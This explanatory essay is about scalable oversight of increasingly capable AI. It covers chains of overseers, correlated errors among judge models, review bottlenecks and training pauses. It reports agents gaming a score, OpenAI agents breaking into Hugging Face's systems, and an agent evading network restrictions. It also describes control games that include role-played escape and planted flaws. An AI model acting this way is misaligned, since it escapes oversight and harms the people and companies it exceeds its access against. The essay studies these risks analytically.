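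A model can also lose a taught motive when the rewards don't conflict with it. Baines and colleagues repeated their clerk experiment with a different model, using assignments in which the charter and the price pointed to the same crew. After supervised fine-tuning, reading about the charter raised the rate of following it by 34 percentage points. After reinforcement learning in which the model answered without reasoning first, the advantage was only 8 points, and the model usually took the cheapest crew. Perhaps picking the lowest price is easier to learn by trial and error than applying a list of rules. When the model could reason first, reinforcement learning reduced the advantage only slightly, but the model often reasoned about the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose the cheaper crew.

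Ordinary fine-tuning can also change a model's values by accident. *Value Drifts* (2025) measured the stances of models with 3 and 4 billion parameters on contested topics throughout post-training. Supervised fine-tuning shifted these stances early and sometimes sharply. The direction of the shift depended on the dataset, even though the datasets were intended mainly to teach models to follow instructions. Later preference training changed the stances very little. A developer who reviews only the training meant to teach values will miss many of these changes.

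The alternative to relying on early lessons to last is to keep teaching. Jagadeesh and colleagues mixed a small share of conversations that rewarded honesty, openness to correction and similar traits into ordinary reinforcement learning, without first training the model on special documents. Their model did better on 44 of 53 tests, including tests of deception and reward hacking, than a model that had the same amount of training without those conversations. It was also harder to make it misbehave with hostile prompts. In a separate test, training on bad medical advice damaged it less than it damaged another model. That other model had had no reinforcement learning, so the protection may have come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the added conversations.

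None of these experiments tracked a model's values as training took it from below its teachers' level to above it. Jagadeesh and colleagues could check their model's health advice against standards written by doctors, and the clerk's choices had a correct answer under the charter. Teachers who keep correcting a model's conduct as it learns need such standards at every step, including for decisions that no doctor or clerk has had to make.

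## Chains of teachers and the pace of AI progress

People who can't judge a model far more capable than they are may still be able to judge one that is only slightly more capable. Nested oversight relies on this. People check a slightly stronger model until they trust it, then use it to check the next one up, and so on, so no overseer has to judge a model far above its own level. But each check in the chain depends on the ones before it, and the chain has to grow as fast as developers build stronger models.

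### Passing labels along a chain

Burns and colleagues tested a simple version, called bootstrapping, in their weak-to-strong experiments. The small teacher labelled examples for a model of intermediate size, which labelled examples for a larger intermediate model, which then taught the largest student.

A chain of teachers clearly helped on chess puzzles, especially with the largest students. When a small teacher taught students directly, accuracy levelled off as the students got larger, but with a chain it kept rising. In preliminary tests, chains brought small gains on language questions and none on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues find this pattern understandable because chess was the only task on which students recovered a smaller share of the performance gap as it widened, so splitting a wide gap into several narrow ones could help most there.

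That explanation seems incomplete. Suppose a teacher is right 60% of the time, three larger students could reach at most 70%, 80% and 90%, and each student recovers 10% of the gap between its teacher's score and its own maximum. If the original teacher taught the largest student directly, that student would score 63%. In a chain, where each student teaches the next, the three would score 61%, 62.9% and 65.6%. A chain should therefore help a little even if the share recovered never changes, but in reward modelling it did not help. One possible reason is that students copied their teachers' mistakes more often when the two models were closer in size, as neighbouring models in a chain are.

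### The odds of getting through every link

Bootstrapping assumes a student that is only trying to fit its labels. A chain of overseers may also have to deal with a model that is trying to get something past them. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat each link as a game between an overseer and a stronger model that tries to evade it. They rate both sides with the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rank players. If the overseer's rating at the game is G and the other model's is H, the overseer wins with probability

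1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer has a 50% chance of succeeding when the ratings are equal, and one chance in eleven when its rating is 400 points lower. The whole chain succeeds only if every link does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each link.

A model's rating at a game can differ from its general ability, because the game may favour one side. For example, if planted flaws are easier to find than to hide, an overseer will usually beat a model of equal general ability. In both cases in the table, the final model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, each link covers an equal share of this gap, and each point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating at the game.

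| Links in the chain | Neither side favoured | Overseer favoured by 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

If neither side is favoured, splitting the 400-point gap into two links raises the overseer's chance of winning at each link from 9% to 24%, but it has to win at both, which happens only about 6% of the time. If the overseer is favoured by 400 points, the gap cancels that advantage when there is a single link, so it wins 50% of the time. With two links, it is 200 points ahead at each and wins each 76% of the time, so the chain holds 58% of the time. With four links, it wins each 85% of the time but wins all four only 52% of the time.

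A chain therefore helps only if the game favours the overseer, and even then too many links make it less reliable. With an advantage of 800 points, the best chain across this gap has two links and succeeds about 94% of the time. Engels and colleagues compare oversight with dangerous technologies that have numerical safety standards. For example, the United States requires the frequency of core damage in a nuclear reactor to be below one in 10,000 per year.

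To get realistic ratings, Engels and colleagues had language models play four kinds of game. These were a party game about finding a hidden opponent, a debate before a judge, a search for a flaw that another model had planted in a program, and a role-played attempt to escape a company's control. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. For a gap of 400 points and the best number of links, they estimated these chances of success:

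| Game | Chance that the chain holds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Party game | 13.5% |
| Planted flaws | 10.0% |
| Role-played escape | 9.4% |

The figure for debate looks much better than it is because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The chances generally fell as the gap widened.

The games also differed in which side gained more from greater ability. In debate, judges did better when they were more capable, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In the search for planted flaws, extra ability helped the attacker much more than the overseer. More of the stronger attackers' flaws worked, though they were no better hidden. Developers who can choose how to check a model's work should prefer methods like debate, in which the checker gains more from ability than the model does.

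The percentages are rough. The researchers measured only single links and calculated the chains from straight lines fitted to the ratings. They told models to be deceptive instead of training them to be, and a model that had learned deception over a long period might be much better at it. People's preferences between chatbots are also an imperfect measure of ability. Finally, the researchers assumed that once an overseer wins, the other model is fit to oversee the next one. Catching a model in a game doesn't make it trustworthy, so a real chain also needs a way to correct models that are caught.

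The danger also adds up over time. Suppose developers hand over to a stronger overseer every τ months, each handover fails with probability p, and a failure is permanent. The chance of having avoided failure after t months is

(1 − p)^(t/τ)

With a handover every four months and a 10% risk each time, this chance falls below one half after about 26 months. With a 1% risk, it takes about 23 years. Faster progress makes handovers more frequent, so each one has to be safer to keep the same level of protection.

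### Overseers with the same blind spots

A developer could strengthen a weak link by using several overseers. If each of three overseers misses 10% of flaws and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss only one flaw in a thousand. If they always miss the same flaws, the second and third overseers add nothing.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure how much models' mistakes overlap in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Simple agreement can mislead because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions by chance. Their measure counts only agreement beyond chance and accounts for which wrong answers the models give and how confident they are. They found that popular models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

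Models also judged similar models leniently. In one example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the correct answers were known, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Goel and colleagues found that the preference for similar models persisted across nine judges after they allowed for accuracy. They also repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of models and found that students gained more from teachers whose mistakes differed from their own. A chain of neighbouring models from one family may therefore be convenient to build, but each model may have little to teach the next.

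Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated how much a panel of similar judges is worth. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 identical ones, they provide about as much evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The researchers made ten judges from five small open models by giving each model two styles of prompt. These judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. The most capable panel consisted of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only about 1.4 independent judges. Two unrelated judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on about 0.6% of questions.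 At this correlation, they would both be wrong on nearly 5%.

On a second set of comparisons, about the safety of answers, the same three judges averaged 71% accuracy, but their majority vote was only 68% accurate. Voting did not help because the judges so often chose the same wrong answer.

Some of the overlap may come from errors in the answer key. If a reference answer is wrong, three judges who give the right answer will all appear to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues checked this for the small models by changing up to 10% of the reference answers, and the correlation barely changed. But those models were wrong more than a third of the time. For judges that are wrong only 8% of the time, a few bad reference answers could account for much more of the apparent overlap.

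Other studies agree that models share errors but differ on how much it helps to use models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap among accurate models and among models from the same developer, whereas Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the average correlation between three older models' forecasting errors at 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Using a different kind of judge may not solve the problem either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that models built specifically to make decisions shared errors with language models. Possible causes include similar training and disagreement among the people who supplied the reference marks.

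Weaker overseers may still be useful because they make different mistakes from stronger ones. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three best models alone reached 93.3%, so a varied panel isn't necessarily the most accurate.

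Multiplying the links' chances of success can underestimate a chain's reliability when the links share blind spots. Suppose two links each hold 90% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, the chain holds 81% of the time, but if the same blind spot causes both failures, it holds 90% of the time. However, a flaw in that blind spot will get past every overseer, and a developer won't discover it by comparing their verdicts, because they will all agree.

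### How fast the student is growing

METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months.

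If each trend continued for a year, these doubling times would extend a 16-hour horizon to very different lengths, as the table shows.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | 16 hours becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 58 hours |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4.2 months | 7.2 times | 116 hours |
| Anthropic | 4 months | 8 times | 128 hours |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 275 hours |

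The fastest estimate is probably a little too fast, because in March 2026 METR corrected its method and lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May, it warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached. The measurement is therefore least reliable for the most capable models, which overseers most need to understand.

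Suppose a person can review work in a quarter of the time another person would need to do it. Reviewing a 16-hour task then takes four hours, so someone with a 40-hour week can review ten. If the horizon doubles every four months, the tasks take 128 hours after a year and each review takes 32, so the same person can review about one a week. A model also fails half the tasks at its 50% horizon, so the reviewer can't assume the work is right.

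This is only an illustration. Developers don't have to give models the longest tasks they can do. Review might take a smaller share of the time if a model documents its work well, or a larger share because the reviewer of a long project has to check how its parts fit together. But people's reading speed stays about the same while models work faster and in more copies, so the gap widens unless people review a smaller share of the work or get much better help.

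### When code outpaces its reviewers

Software companies already face this problem. Programmers usually submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

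The company roughly reached its target after ten months. By then AI had written about 90% of pull requests. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. A typical human reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment.

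Code quality did not visibly suffer. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were not especially likely to submit a bug fix soon after an AI-written change. Perhaps much of the earlier human review was unnecessary, or the AI reviewers caught what people would have caught. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss outages, undiscovered flaws and code that will be hard to maintain. A security hole might not show up in such figures for years.

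*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found a similar pattern in public AI projects run by 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the typical regular contributor came to submit nearly three times as much code. The number of human comments per line of code fell to 36% of its earlier level for changes with traceable AI use and to 46% for the rest. If people had written the same number of comments on nearly three times as much code, the rate would have fallen to about 35%. In both studies, people seem to have had a roughly fixed capacity for careful review, and little of it went to the extra code.

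People continued to formally review about 80% of changes without detectable AI use, but the share fell below 30% for accounts that submit large numbers of changes automatically. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises other research in which many changes written by AI agents received no human review. Some developers now omit human review deliberately. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

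AI laboratories report the same pressure. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic prediction that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". People who stop reading code may also become worse at judging it. Bodkin and colleagues describe randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at finding errors. On average they were not significantly faster.

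### Hundreds of proofs at once

Mathematics has better checking tools than most fields, so it should be one of the last fields where checkers fall behind. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of results. Many present claimed solutions to problems that had been open for decades. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a commercial product.

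*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results, about 156, came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The other 216 or so depend on human readers. If each took an expert a month to check, the total would be 18 years of work, though many experts could share it. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in a proof and revised another fourteen. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics.

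One result shows how much less mathematicians have to read when they can use a proof checker. The model produced a claimed proof that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed, is never zero in a region where mathematicians had been unable to rule out zeros. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement of the result takes only nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function. A mathematician can read those nine lines to see what the proof is meant to establish and let the computer check the proof itself. However, when Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had yet confirmed for the release as a whole that the formal statements match the original problems.

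Unchecked results can also depend on one another. Another paper claims that no computer program can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release, neither of which anyone had confirmed. To be sure of the proof, a reader has to check those results too, so the difficulty of nested oversight also arises within a single body of work.

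OpenAI's previous release, in August, was small enough to check completely. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had fully verified Lean proofs. But Scientific American reported that experts who read the manuscript found that two of the most exciting results used earlier ideas without proper credit, which a proof checker doesn't test for. Between the two releases, the number of machine-checked results grew from ten to about 156, while those without a machine check grew from none to about 216.

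### Can the teachers speed up too?

If students improve because AI does more of the research, AI could also speed up research on teaching and checking them. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, agents almost closed the gap on their main task within days, though some gamed the score. Companies are starting to use AI for research more broadly. Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher.

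Bodkin and colleagues explain that Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. A person can approve a result without understanding it. The same agents can also speed up capabilities work, which has clearer measures of success than oversight work. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight methods such as debate in production. Automated alignment research would therefore have to produce methods that work and convince overworked people, with good reasons, that they work.

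Proof checkers could also do more of the work of reviewing software. A company could require proof that a payment program never debits an account twice, and that rule would stay short and readable however long the program became. People could then focus on writing the right requirements and on questions that no program can settle.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether researchers understand their work instead of checking all of it. In a comprehension audit, independent experts select a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The researchers may not use AI to answer. If nobody on the team can explain an important part, the company has to pause the release of any system that depends on that part until somebody can.

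Such audits could keep pace with growing output because they rely on sampling. If a team doesn't understand a share f of its work, the chance that n random audits find at least one such case is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If f is 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding one, whether the team has produced a hundred pieces of work or a hundred thousand. If f is 5%, it takes 90 audits. The method is therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding but poor at finding one dangerous flaw, because a problem that affects one piece of work in a thousand would take about 4,600 random audits to find with the same certainty. A team that passes may also have overlooked a mistake in work it understands. No laboratory has tried the audits yet.

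### Slowing the student down

Developers can also give the teachers more time by slowing down, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic did so briefly. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

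A more serious pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that an agent in training had evaded a network restriction and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. It planned to resume training only when it was confident it had added enough safeguards. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

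These decisions show that monitoring can find problems before a model's release and that companies will sometimes accept delays because of them. But a two-week pause is about a ninth of a four-month doubling period. It may be long enough to close a known security hole, but not to train many new reviewers or develop a method for judging work that nobody understands. The pauses also followed specific incidents, and a gradual loss of understanding might never produce an incident clear enough to trigger a pause.

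A rule could require a pause before such an incident occurs. Bodkin and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on how often people have to intervene in their agents' work, but that neither has proposed a level at which to limit further automation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

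Competition makes it hard for a company to slow down alone. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was progressing much faster because it was increasingly able to build its successors, and called for companies and governments to coordinate the pace of development. Anthropic also promised to give outside evaluators access similar to its employees', and OpenAI made the same commitment. At the end of the month, six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable agreement with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors.
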